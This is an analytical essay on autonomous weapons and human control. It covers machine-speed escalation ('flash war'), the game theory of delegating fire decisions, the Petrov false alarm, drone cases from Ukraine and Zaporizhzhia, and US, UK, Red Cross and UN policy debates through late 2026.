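People do not defer to machines on every question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, even when they agreed with its advice. None of those with a robot adviser described following it blindly. These were their own accounts, though, and people who defer to a machine may not notice or admit it. Soldiers may also question a machine's assessment of whether a strike is justified but accept its identification of the target. If that identification is wrong, any moral judgement about the strike can be worthless.

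People also make many mistakes without a machine. Holbrook's participants misidentified 28 per cent of the images in the laboratory and 35 per cent online before the robot gave its opinion. If the robot had been right 95 per cent of the time, their willingness to follow it would have saved simulated civilians. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the Vincennes, which shot down an airliner although its Aegis system had accurate data. Training operators only to distrust the machine would not have saved the airliner.

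## When fast systems on both sides react to each other

The figure of 11 seconds for an attentive supervisor to issue a veto was based on one machine and a target that did not react. If the target is another fast machine, the two can react to each other several times before either supervisor acts. This can happen even if both machines work exactly as designed.

Suppose two rival states fly armed patrol drones along a border, and each drone follows rules that look cautious on their own.

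1. A gust pushes drone B towards the border. Drone A's rule is to track anything that comes within 5 kilometres, so it points its fire-control radar at B.
2. Drone B's rule is to jam any fire-control radar that locks on to it.
3. Drone A's rule treats jamming as preparation for an attack and calls a second drone forward.
4. Drone B's rule is to fire when two hostile aircraft close in on it.

If each response takes half a second, B fires 2 seconds after coming within range. Neither state would have found the problem by testing its own drone, because neither knows the other's rules. Scharre makes this point in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a 2016 working paper for the American think tank CNAS. He uses the sociologist Charles Perrow's term "tight coupling" for systems in which one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene.

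Two American systems came close to this in Iraq in 2003. The day after the Tornado shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an F-16, and the pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, according to CNAS. Nobody died. The pilot's response was reasonable for someone who believed a missile battery was about to shoot at him, and destroying the radar ended the exchange.

### How many exchanges fit in before a person steps in

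The number of exchanges that two machines complete before a person steps in is roughly

N = T / (tA + tB)

where T is the person's response time, and tA and tB are the times the two machines take to respond to each other. One exchange is one response from each side.

| A's response time | B's response time | Exchanges in 11 s | Exchanges in 30 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 11 | 30 |
| 0.5 s | 5 s | 2 | About 5 |
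| 5 s | 5 s | About 1 | 3 |

One side can slow the whole cycle, because the slower machine accounts for most of the total time. But five seconds per response may still be too fast. At that rate, drone B would fire after 20 seconds. A supervisor who needed 11 seconds could intervene after the jamming but before the second drone moved, while one who needed 30 would be too late to prevent the shot.

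Also, a supervisor can switch off only their own side's machine. If stopping the fight took a ten-minute call between the two governments and each response took half a second, the formula would give 600 exchanges during the call, assuming the machines did not run out of ammunition.

Even a long series of exchanges does little harm if each response is milder than the last. With two responses per exchange, each 10 per cent stronger than the one before, the responses become about 1.8 times as strong after three exchanges and about 300 times as strong after 30. If each is 10 per cent weaker, they fall to about 0.2 per cent of their original strength after 30 exchanges. Nobody can measure the "strength" of a radar lock or a warning shot this neatly, but whether an exchange escalates depends on the rules the systems follow, and if it does, faster systems will escalate further before someone notices.

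Even a slow exchange between automated systems can escalate if no one is watching. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were using programs that set prices based on each other's. For a book about flies, one program set its price at about 1.27 times its rival's, and the other set its price at 0.998 times the first one's. The programs changed their prices only about once a day, but each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent, and the book's price reached nearly $23.7 million.

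### The flash crash of May 2010

The usual example of fast automated systems escalating together is also from a market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down more than 9 per cent on the day.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, according to the official report quoted in an LSE article. Each minute, the program sold 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, absorbed the first sales for about nine minutes and then began selling aggressively, which raised the trading volume and made the fund's program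 sell faster.

The high-frequency programs also passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the trading volume without adding new buyers. If 1,000 contracts change hands ten times in a minute, the volume is 10,000. A program that sells 9 per cent of the volume then sells 900 contracts, instead of the 90 it would sell if each contract changed hands once. Trading records show that the high-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days.

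At 2:45:28, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software automatically paused trading in these contracts for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through, according to the Institute for Financial Markets (IFM, 2011). Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover.

Researchers and officials still dispute how much the fund's program was to blame. In 2015, the US Justice Department charged a London-based trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator said his conduct was "at least significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that contributed to the crash. Scharre concludes that automated trading at least made the crash worse. If the trader did exploit the programs' predictable behaviour, the comparison with war is more worrying, because an enemy has even more reason to provoke a predictable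 machine.

### Where the comparison with war fails

War lacks two of the market's safeguards. After the crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from those of a few minutes earlier, but nobody can undo a missile strike. The five-second pause stopped both buyers and sellers because all trades in these contracts went through one exchange. In war, Scharre writes, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", so the two sides would have to agree on any halting mechanism and trust each other to obey it.

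But weapons have physical limits that trades do not. A missile flying at 900 metres per second takes 33 seconds to cover 30 kilometres. If each side fires only after the other's missile lands, one exchange takes more than a minute, and a person who needs 30 seconds can step in before it ends. If each side fires as soon as it detects a launch, the exchange may take only a second, but a drone with two missiles can still fire only twice.

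These limits mostly don't apply to radar locks, jamming and cyberattacks, which take effect almost at once and use no ammunition. A fast exchange therefore seems most likely to start with them, and the first missile might come only at the end, as in the example of the border drones.

### Flash war, hyperwar and the battlefield singularity

Scharre calls the military equivalent of a flash crash a "flash war" in Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018). In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, he described interactions so fast that they escalate in ways people struggle to control. He is describing an accidental escalation that neither government chose.

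John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, the founder of an AI company, used the word "hyperwar" in a 2017 article. They meant conflict in which people make almost none of the decisions in the OODA loop, so each cycle takes almost no time. A state could choose to fight this way, and Allen and Husain wanted the United States to prepare for it.

Chinese military scholars have described a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves faster than people can make decisions. *A Stable Nuclear Future* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) cites the idea from a study by the analyst Elsa Kania. Unlike the idea of a flash war, it concerns how a war proceeds, whatever started it.

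No documented war has begun with automated systems escalating against each other. As of December 2019, Horowitz and colleagues knew of no accidental war of any kind, though they did know of cases of unintended escalation. The mistaken shootdowns of 2020, 2024 and 2026 are not counterexamples, because the aircraft were civilian or friendly and there was no enemy machine to fire back.

*AI and Autonomy in War*, by the American research organisation CNA, argues that common fears about autonomous weapons ignore how armed forces use them, as part of a larger process for deciding on the use of force. It considers the resulting risk of civilian casualties and friendly fire low. Such a process can prevent escalation if commanders keep rival drones apart or decide beforehand which of them may fire. But it does not slow down two systems that are already in automatic mode and within range of each other,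 and a low risk of friendly fire does not necessarily mean a low risk of escalation.

People could also escalate quickly without fully autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, begin an article with a fictional flash war in which neither side has deployed them. The formula supports this idea, though the story itself is not evidence. If an operator on each side approves the machine's recommendation within 5 seconds, the two sides can complete three exchanges in the 30 seconds before a more senior person steps in.

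### Why each side might delegate the decision

One argument for automatic fire is that a state must not react more slowly than its competitors. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with Scharre, quotes former US Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work, who asked how the United States would respond if its competitors' machines made faster but bad decisions.

Suppose sides A and B each take 5 seconds to respond. If A lets software decide when to fire and cuts its time to 0.5 seconds, it gains a lead of 4.5 seconds. When B does the same, A loses that lead, and 30 exchanges can now happen in the time that three used to take. Horowitz and colleagues similarly argue that automation in general may help when only one side has it but do harm when both do.

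A table of outcomes shows why both sides might still do it. A's result comes first in each pair, and 4 is the best.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets a better result by delegating, and the same is true for B. Both therefore delegate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if neither delegated. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

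With these numbers, however, A would delegate even if it were certain that B would not. The usual argument, that each side delegates because it expects the other to, requires different numbers. Suppose delegating alone is worth only 2.5, because the machine sometimes shoots down a friendly aircraft or starts a fight that nobody wanted. A then prefers to keep human approval as long as B does. If A thinks that B will delegate with probability p, keeping human approval is worth 3 − 2p on average and delegating is worth 2.5 − 0.5p. A should keep human approval if p is less than one-third. In this version, each side delegates because it fears that the other will, so credible reassurance could stop the race.

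The result changes again if delegation by both sides is the worst outcome, for instance because it could lead to nuclear war. If that outcome is worth 0 to each side, a side that expects the other to delegate does better to keep human approval and get 1. But each side would like to delegate first and make the other give way, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. Delegating first works only if the other side knows about it. Horowitz and colleagues point out that automation is software, which is hard to demonstrate before a crisis. They compare a state in this position to a driver who has torn out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window.

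Secrecy also makes agreements difficult. States that expect to face each other for years could keep human approval for each shot, on the understanding that if one lets its machines decide, the other will follow. But a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a human approves each shot, so it is hard for either state to tell if the other has kept to the agreement.

The weakest assumption in the first table is that deciding to fire faster brings a large advantage. It holds best in dogfights and saturation attacks. Elsewhere, a state that automates steering, tracking and aiming but has a person approve each shot already gets much of the speed, so it has less to gain from letting the machine decide when to fire.

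### RAND's wargame

The American research organisation RAND explored these interactions in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The players managed a conflict involving AI and autonomous systems, and could choose how much autonomy to give their own systems. They used these settings to show the other side how determined they were.

The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Horowitz and colleagues use that term when an attacker acts deliberately but does not know that the act crosses a line the other side cares about. They call escalation accidental when the act itself is unintended, as when equipment malfunctions. Drone B's shot in the border example is hard to classify because its owners intended the rule but not its use on that day.

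A player who switches to a more automatic setting to look determined also leaves both sides less time to settle the crisis. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to de-escalate. A human crew might take an opponent's turn away from the border as an offer to stop, while a machine would detect the turn but hold back only if its designers had given it a rule for that case.

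RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends wargaming additional scenarios. A wargame can show that fast systems might cause escalation, but not how often they would. To measure the effect of speed, researchers would have to run the same scenario many times with fast and slow systems. The result would still depend on the organisers' assumptions about how real machines behave.

### Fear of losing quickly

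At worst, a conventional fight could make a nuclear power afraid of losing before it could respond. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that the country's leaders might then put nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders decide when to launch, automate more of the launch process, or strike first. They expect the greatest risk-taking from states that doubt whether their nuclear weapons would survive a first strike.

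They also describe how automation could give leaders more time. If missiles were 30 minutes away and automation cut the time for processing data and sending orders from 10 minutes to 4, without making the warning less reliable, leaders would have 6 more minutes to decide. Better information could also reassure them that no surprise attack was under way. But a process with fewer steps may also have fewer safeguards against an accident.

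The Soviet Union reportedly built a system called Perimeter partly to relieve this pressure. According to former officers, leaders could activate it in a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, it would check whether it could still communicate with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within about 15 minutes to an hour, authority to launch passed to officers in a bunker. Because retaliation no longer depended on the leaders' survival, they had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was, and some former officials said the Soviet Union never put such a system into service.

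In a paper that predates the one on the OODA loop, Johnson argues that using AI to support strategic decisions will be "fundamentally destabilizing" because it replaces human critical thinking, empathy, creativity and intuition. That goes too far as a general claim, since software that exposes a false alarm would make a crisis safer. But a Soviet computer program called VRYAN shows that the danger is real. It was meant to warn leaders when they would need to strike first to prevent the United States from gaining decisive military superiority. Intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears, and the program's assessments then reinforced those fears. This did not happen at machine speed, so more time does not help much if all the information comes from people who expect the same thing.

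### What a delay was worth in 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Soviet procedure required the officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report an attack to his superiors, who would have only minutes to decide whether to retaliate. He reported a malfunction instead. Sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered the false alarm.

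Petrov had no proof that the alarm was false. The computer reported an attack with its highest level of confidence, while he put the odds at 50/50. He doubted the alarm because the warning system was new and a first strike with only five missiles made no sense. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that an operator could have questioned the computer's interpretation more easily if the alert had reported a "flash", which is what the satellites had measured.

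Petrov's 50/50 estimate was enough because the two possible mistakes had very different consequences. If the attack had been real, five missiles could have killed a great many people but could not have destroyed the Soviet Union's more than 1,000 land-based missiles, so it could still have retaliated. Treating a false alarm as an attack could have started a nuclear war. Waiting would have been much riskier if the screen had shown hundreds of missiles, because the Soviet Union might have lost many of its own missiles before it could launch them.

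Petrov did not have the authority to launch missiles, and Scharre acknowledges that it is unclear how Petrov's superiors would have treated a report of an attack. They could have called Washington on the hotline, but they would have learned very little from a denial, because an attacker would also have denied attacking. Ground radars offered a better check because they worked independently of the satellites, although they could not detect missiles until the missiles came over the horizon. An automatic system could also have waited for the radars, but only if its designers had programmed it to.

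## When speed justifies firing without a human decision

Petrov had a few minutes to doubt his computer, but some attacks leave a crew only seconds. Supporters of automatic fire argue that the crew should then let the machine fire by itself. Armed forces also let machines decide for other reasons, mainly because jamming cuts the radio link to the operator or because they have more drones than operators. Those reasons need a separate defence, since they would apply even if the operator had an hour to think.

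### The argument in four premises

The argument from speed concludes that a machine may fire at a particular kind of target without a human decision. It depends on four premises:

1. The decision window is too short for a person, and the defender has no way to lengthen it, such as detecting the target sooner.
2. No decision that a person made earlier would serve instead.
3. The machine identifies this kind of target well enough in the place where it will operate.
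4. Holding fire would cost more than the machine's likely errors.

The first two premises show only that no person can decide in time. The machine could still hold fire, so the argument also depends on the other two.

Pre-authorising a gun to fire is also a human decision, even if a captain does it in the morning and the gun fires in the evening. How much human control this provides depends on how well the captain could foresee what the gun would fire at.

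A simple sum shows what the fourth premise requires. Let p be the probability that the object is a real attacker. Let H be the number of deaths to expect if the crew hold fire and it is an attacker, and E the number to expect if they shoot and it is something else. Holding fire then costs pH lives on average and firing costs (1 − p)E, so firing costs fewer when

p > E / (E + H)

The formula assumes that a shot always stops the attacker. It also counts every life equally, which the laws of war do not.

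### A missile approaching a ship

The supersonic missile in the earlier example left the crew about 19 seconds, or 4 if they wanted time for a second shot. An attentive supervisor needs about 11 seconds to stop a mistaken shot. The first premise therefore holds for a fast missile if the ship needs time for a second shot, and for several missiles at once. It fails for a single subsonic missile that the radar detects at the horizon, because the crew has about 80 seconds.

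The second premise usually fails. A captain can set the rules for automatic mode hours beforehand with a good idea of what the gun will fire at, since hardly anything except a missile flies at 900 metres per second just above the sea. In this case, speed is a good reason to make the human decision early rather than to do without one.

Identification is harder if the missile is subsonic, because a jet can fly as fast and as low. What the fourth premise requires then depends on which aircraft the crew could mistake for a missile. Suppose a missile that nobody shoots at has an even chance of hitting the ship and would kill 40 of the crew, so that H is 20. If the only possible mistake is a friendly jet carrying two people, firing is expected to kill fewer people than holding fire if p exceeds 9 per cent. If it is an airliner carrying 290, p has to exceed 94 per cent. If one in a hundred mistakes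 would be an airliner and the rest jets, the threshold is about 20 per cent, more than double the figure for the jet alone.

The probability p also changes with place and time. A fast, low track is probably a missile during an attack in airspace closed to civilian traffic, but probably an aircraft near a busy airport in peacetime. A captain who switches on automatic mode is in effect estimating p for the next few hours, and on USS Gettysburg that estimate would have relied on identification equipment that did not work.

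### A drone approaching troops near civilians

A crew that detects a small drone at 800 metres has 17.5 seconds to respond, and tracking and aiming may take 10 of them. One soldier might manage to approve one shot in the remaining 7.5 seconds, but not three if three drones arrive together. The first premise therefore often holds, although placing a sensor 400 metres further out would add 10 seconds against a drone flying at 40 metres per second.

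How well an earlier decision would work depends on whether the troops stay where they are. A unit guarding a bridge can mark the directions in which its gun must never fire, but a patrol driving through a village would have to work them out again in every street.

Software can recognise a small drone fairly easily, but identifying whether it belongs to the enemy, the troops' own side or a journalist is much harder. Shooting down the wrong drone matters less than shooting down the wrong crewed aircraft, because the drone has nobody on board.

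Near civilians, though, even a correct identification isn't enough to justify firing, because bullets that miss the drone can hit bystanders. Suppose the gun stops 60 per cent of attack drones, and those that get through kill a soldier half the time. Firing at a real attack drone then saves 0.3 lives on average. If one burst in 50 kills a bystander, firing saves lives overall as long as there is at least a 7 per cent chance that the drone is hostile. If houses behind the drone raise that risk to one burst in five, the chance has to be at least 67 per cent.

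The software may recognise the drone equally well in both situations. They differ in what is behind the drone, and a machine that has only learned to recognise drones has no information about that. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires an attacker to judge, not just calculate, whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, which might include using a different weapon. For example, an interceptor that catches the drone over an empty field would do less harm than a gun.

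### People and vehicles that threaten nobody at that moment

A supply truck driving towards a wood 1.5 kilometres away at 15 metres per second will be out of sight in 100 seconds, which is longer than a ship's crew gets against a subsonic missile. If the truck has parked, the attacker may have hours. The first premise fails, and the second fails with it, since a person has time to choose the target.

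Targets are also hardest to identify here. Ukraine's Saker Scout drone can look for 47 preset categories of military equipment as well as infantry, according to the Financial Times' *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval*. Recognising a soldier is not enough to show that an attack is lawful, because the law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. It also protects civilians, who may wear similar clothes or drive similar trucks. And an attacker who holds fire loses an opportunity, whereas the ship's crew could lose their lives within seconds. The opportunity may be valuable, since a soldier who escapes can attack the next day, but that leaves plenty of time for a person to decide whether to fire.

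Jamming is a better reason for autonomy in such attacks. A drone flying at 30 metres per second that loses its radio link 2 kilometres from the target has to fly the last 67 seconds by itself. If the operator chose the truck before the link failed, the software only has to steer towards it. Until recently, Russia and Ukraine used machine vision on a large scale only in this way, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation. If the link fails before the target comes into view, the drone has to turn back or choose a target itself. Both armies also have drones that trail an optical fibre, which cannot be jammed but limits their range.

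An uncrewed aircraft can wait longer than a soldier before firing, because nobody on board dies if it waits too long. The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued for autonomous weapons on this basis, saying that a machine does not need to shoot first to save itself. He may be right, but the point weakens the case that speed justifies firing without a human decision, since a machine that can wait for better evidence can often wait for a person to decide.

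### The ten quadcopters of 2024

Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the Ukrainian manufacturer now building the battery of 64 interceptors, says machines have already attacked soldiers without a human decision about each target. At a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy, he described a 2024 test in which Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar, set to search for targets and attack them with no link to an operator. "Everything it sees will be killed", he said, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). People later flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

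The evidence for this comes from one man who makes such drones. Nobody watched the attack, and the later flights could not show which drone hit what, how the software had classified the targets or whether anybody had tried to surrender. If each drone could destroy one target, the ten destroyed only about three. The others may have missed, found nothing or hit a target that another drone had already hit.

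Kokhanovskyy's description suggests that the operators relied on choosing a place where anything the drones found would be a fair target, which would make recognising individual targets less important. That could work on a stretch of front that civilians had long since left, but it would not protect a medic or a surrendering soldier.

Nothing in his account suggests that speed made autonomy necessary. A pilot would have time to decide whether to attack a truck and a few soldiers on the ground. Jamming is a more likely motive, because it can't cut off a drone that flies without a radio link. But jamming can't have prevented piloted flights there the whole time, since piloted drones inspected the results. Ten drones that need no pilots would also take fewer people to operate. Since this was a test, though, the simplest explanation is that the manufacturer and the army wanted to see whether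 the drones worked.

An academic who commented on the test concluded that it must have shown keeping people in the loop to be more effective. That would explain why the mission was not repeated, but Ukraine's rules would also explain it.

### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia, 6 July 2026

A small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. In The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, calls this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians.

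The Ukrainian officials and experts who examined the wreckage had several reasons to think that no person was steering the drones. The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Inside, investigators found a small Nvidia computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The computer was not encrypted, so they could read its stored pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course. They could also read its code, which they said showed what kinds of objects the drone had been trained to attack.

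This is good evidence that nobody could control the drone in flight, but the evidence for what it was aiming at is weaker. Investigators believe that operators programmed it to fly to the petrol station and that it then picked out propane tanks by itself, but they inferred this from the code and the location. Almost all of the evidence comes from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, but the published article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three.

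Speed cannot have been the reason for autonomy, because a petrol station doesn't move and the drone's operators could have studied it for a week. Jamming is a much better explanation. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* reports that Ukrainian intelligence examined another Russian model, the V2U, which also compares its camera's view with stored pictures. They thought it probably did so because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite navigation unreliable. A shortage of pilots may also have contributed, since Russia launched these drones in waves and a group of six would otherwise need several people to fly it, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

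According to The Insider, the three people died when the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded there. The drone failed at steering, which machines are supposed to do better than people, so the case differs from the usual picture of a machine choosing the wrong victim. Humans decided to attack the petrol station, which is normally a civilian object that the law protects.

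A pilot with a live picture might have seen the people and turned away. But human control protects civilians only if the operator wants to spare them. A United Nations inquiry concluded in 2025 that Russian operators watching live video had deliberately attacked civilians in and around Kherson.

Jamming can also confuse the software that is supposed to make a drone immune to it. On 7 May 2026, two Ukrainian drones heading for a Russian oil facility hit an oil facility in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian interference. Western officials told the Financial Times that the Latvian military had also discussed the theory that jamming confused the drones, which then locked on to the wrong facility by themselves.

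### The American exception for fast defence

The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the armed forces use them. People who authorise or operate the weapons must also follow the law of war and their rules of engagement (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

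The exception for supervised defence waives the senior review for weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people on board, against time-critical or saturation attacks. An operator must supervise the weapon, and it may select only objects as targets, not people. These conditions are close to the four premises. The attack leaves little time, the target is fairly simple for a machine to recognise, and people will probably die if nobody fires.

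But the directive does not forbid autonomous weapons that fall outside the exception. A drone that hunted soldiers could still be approved through the senior review, which speed lets a weapon skip. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so it is hard to judge how strict the review is in practice.

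In a memorandum signed on 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, President Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and the Pentagon to update the directive. The deadline for the update is early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Senator Ruben Gallego, a former Marine, objected in a letter to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, warning that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk (Gallego, 2026). He also asked about safeguards if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement.

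Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, written while the directive's update was pending, points out that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The Pentagon could let those weapons fire without a human decision by adding a paragraph to the directive, without changing the hardware.

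The memorandum followed other moves in the same direction. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that in January Hegseth told the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then took what the magazine calls unprecedented coercive action against the company.

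### Britain, Ukraine and the officers' views

The debate in Britain has been more about what rivals will do than about reaction speed. In May 2026 Al Carns, a former Marine who was then armed forces minister, told the Financial Times that there must always be a human in the loop, but that Britain must be able to take the human out when required because "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". These statements are compatible only if having a human in the loop is a setting that a commander can turn off.

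Carns said his views were consistent with government policy, and the wording of the policy gives him some support. Since 2022 the policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which need not mean that a person approves each attack. The British campaign group Article 36 complained at the time, in *New UK Government position on “autonomous weapons”*, that the policy drew a line but lacked detail. Britain also told the United Nations in 2024 that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop them, but it defined these as weapons without context-appropriate human involvement.

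His argument is the one behind the delegation race, and it doesn't show that a person has too little time to decide. An enemy that doesn't care about human control shortens that time only if its weapons arrive faster as a result. Carns resigned in June, according to Navy Leaders' *£5bn For Drones Revealed As Defence Investment Plan Published At Last* (2026). At the end of that month, the UK Government's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) promised "clear policy frameworks" on the responsible use of AI.

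Military officials disagree less sharply than the public debate suggests. A senior British military official warned in a lecture that adversaries would probably use autonomous weapons in any conflict, and said that "machines are already hunting humans on the battlefield in Ukraine". Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that a senior American special operations officer wants troops to make sure AI uses force only against the targets they mean to hit. They could both be right, because the British official was predicting what enemies will do and the American was setting a condition that a weapon has to meet regardless.

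Ukraine has stronger reasons than Britain to loosen its rules, since it is fighting a larger army under heavy jamming. Its ban on fully autonomous targeting in the last stage of an attack was still in force when Kokhanovskyy spoke, but other officials at the event said the government was discussing more flexible rules with manufacturers. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, has said that in Russian-annexed Crimea, Ukrainian forces are testing systems that select targets independently. These tests seem to conflict with the ban, unless it exempts tests or covers only attacks on people.

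### The Red Cross and the campaigners

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people, and restricts the rest. Its president told diplomats in *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025) that humans must "retain control of life and death decisions, whatever the context". Taken literally, that would rule out using speed to justify firing without a human decision. But the detailed position that the ICRC published in 2021 would allow autonomous weapons to attack military objects under supervision, with limits on where and for how long. The ICRC also suggested confining them to places without civilians.

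Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) also calls for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for "meaningful human control" over the others. The coalition worries that diplomats now talk only about compliance with the law and so play down the wider importance of human control. Before the November conference, the coalition, Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch warned in a joint statement of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026).

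Better software could in principle weaken some of these objections by reducing unlawful killings and bias. But the ethical objection to letting a machine select a person to kill does not depend on error rates, so it would remain even if a machine satisfied the third and fourth premises perfectly. Supporters of autonomy reply that being killed by a human is no better for the victim, and that a more accurate machine might spare bystanders. Testing the software will not settle this disagreement, because it is about what makes a killing wrong.

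The positions differ least over the ship's gun and most over attacks on people.

| | Missile approaching a ship | Drone approaching troops near civilians | People who threaten nobody at that moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive (2023) | Allowed under supervision, without senior review | The same, if the weapon defends a base or a crewed vehicle | Possible after senior review |
| Red Cross | Allowed within limits | Doubtful, because civilians are present | Banned |
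| Stop Killer Robots | Allowed under meaningful human control | Allowed under meaningful human control | Banned |

### The experts' text of September 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) spent the last three of those years working on a text about lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), and adopted it by consensus at a session that ended early on 5 September 2026.

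According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text describes what counts as such a weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts weapons that cannot comply. Before the session, ICRC (2026) urged governments not to weaken the definition, because every later provision depends on it.

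The group's December 2025 draft, CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2026), would prohibit using lethal autonomous weapons to attack civilians, though the law already forbids attacking civilians with any weapon. It would also bar states from making or acquiring weapons they cannot use lawfully, except for a small number for training and developing countermeasures. The draft also calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

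"Context-appropriate" allows the amount of control to vary with the situation. A captain on the open sea might only need to switch on a gun and watch it, while in a town a person might have to approve each shot. The wording resembles both the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" and Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement", which helps to explain how governments that disagree about almost everything else could accept it. It also leaves open the hardest question, which is whether choosing a drone's area and type of target before launch counts as control if the person then loses contact with it.

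Russia, the United States and others insisted on cuts. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text no longer mentions the design and development of weapons or ethical considerations, and that it covers only international humanitarian law instead of all international law. The final text also drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. These cuts bear directly on the third premise, because an operator needs to know how predictable and reliable a machine is before relying on its identification.

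Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that the text leaves a gap for jammed drones. The text covers human control before and during deployment, but once a drone has lost its link, only what people did before launch can count. In Zaporizhzhia, he writes, the operators chose a type of target rather than a particular victim, so a court could struggle to establish that they intended the deaths. The text also places no responsibility on the companies that build the systems.

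The gap may be smaller than Castellanos-Jankiewicz suggests. The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and someone who launches a drone that cannot verify them may break that rule at launch. He accepts that such an attack could be unlawful. His argument is stronger for criminal trials, because a prosecutor generally has to prove intent or knowledge, and a jammed drone may leave no record of what its camera captured.

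Russia and the United States have argued that existing law is enough to govern autonomous weapons, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Others want new rules because existing law places duties on states and people but not on machines. Both sides agree that humanitarian law applies to these weapons.

### The November conference

The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The conference decides by consensus among 128 states, so a single objection can block a proposal. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), an AFP report, names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents.

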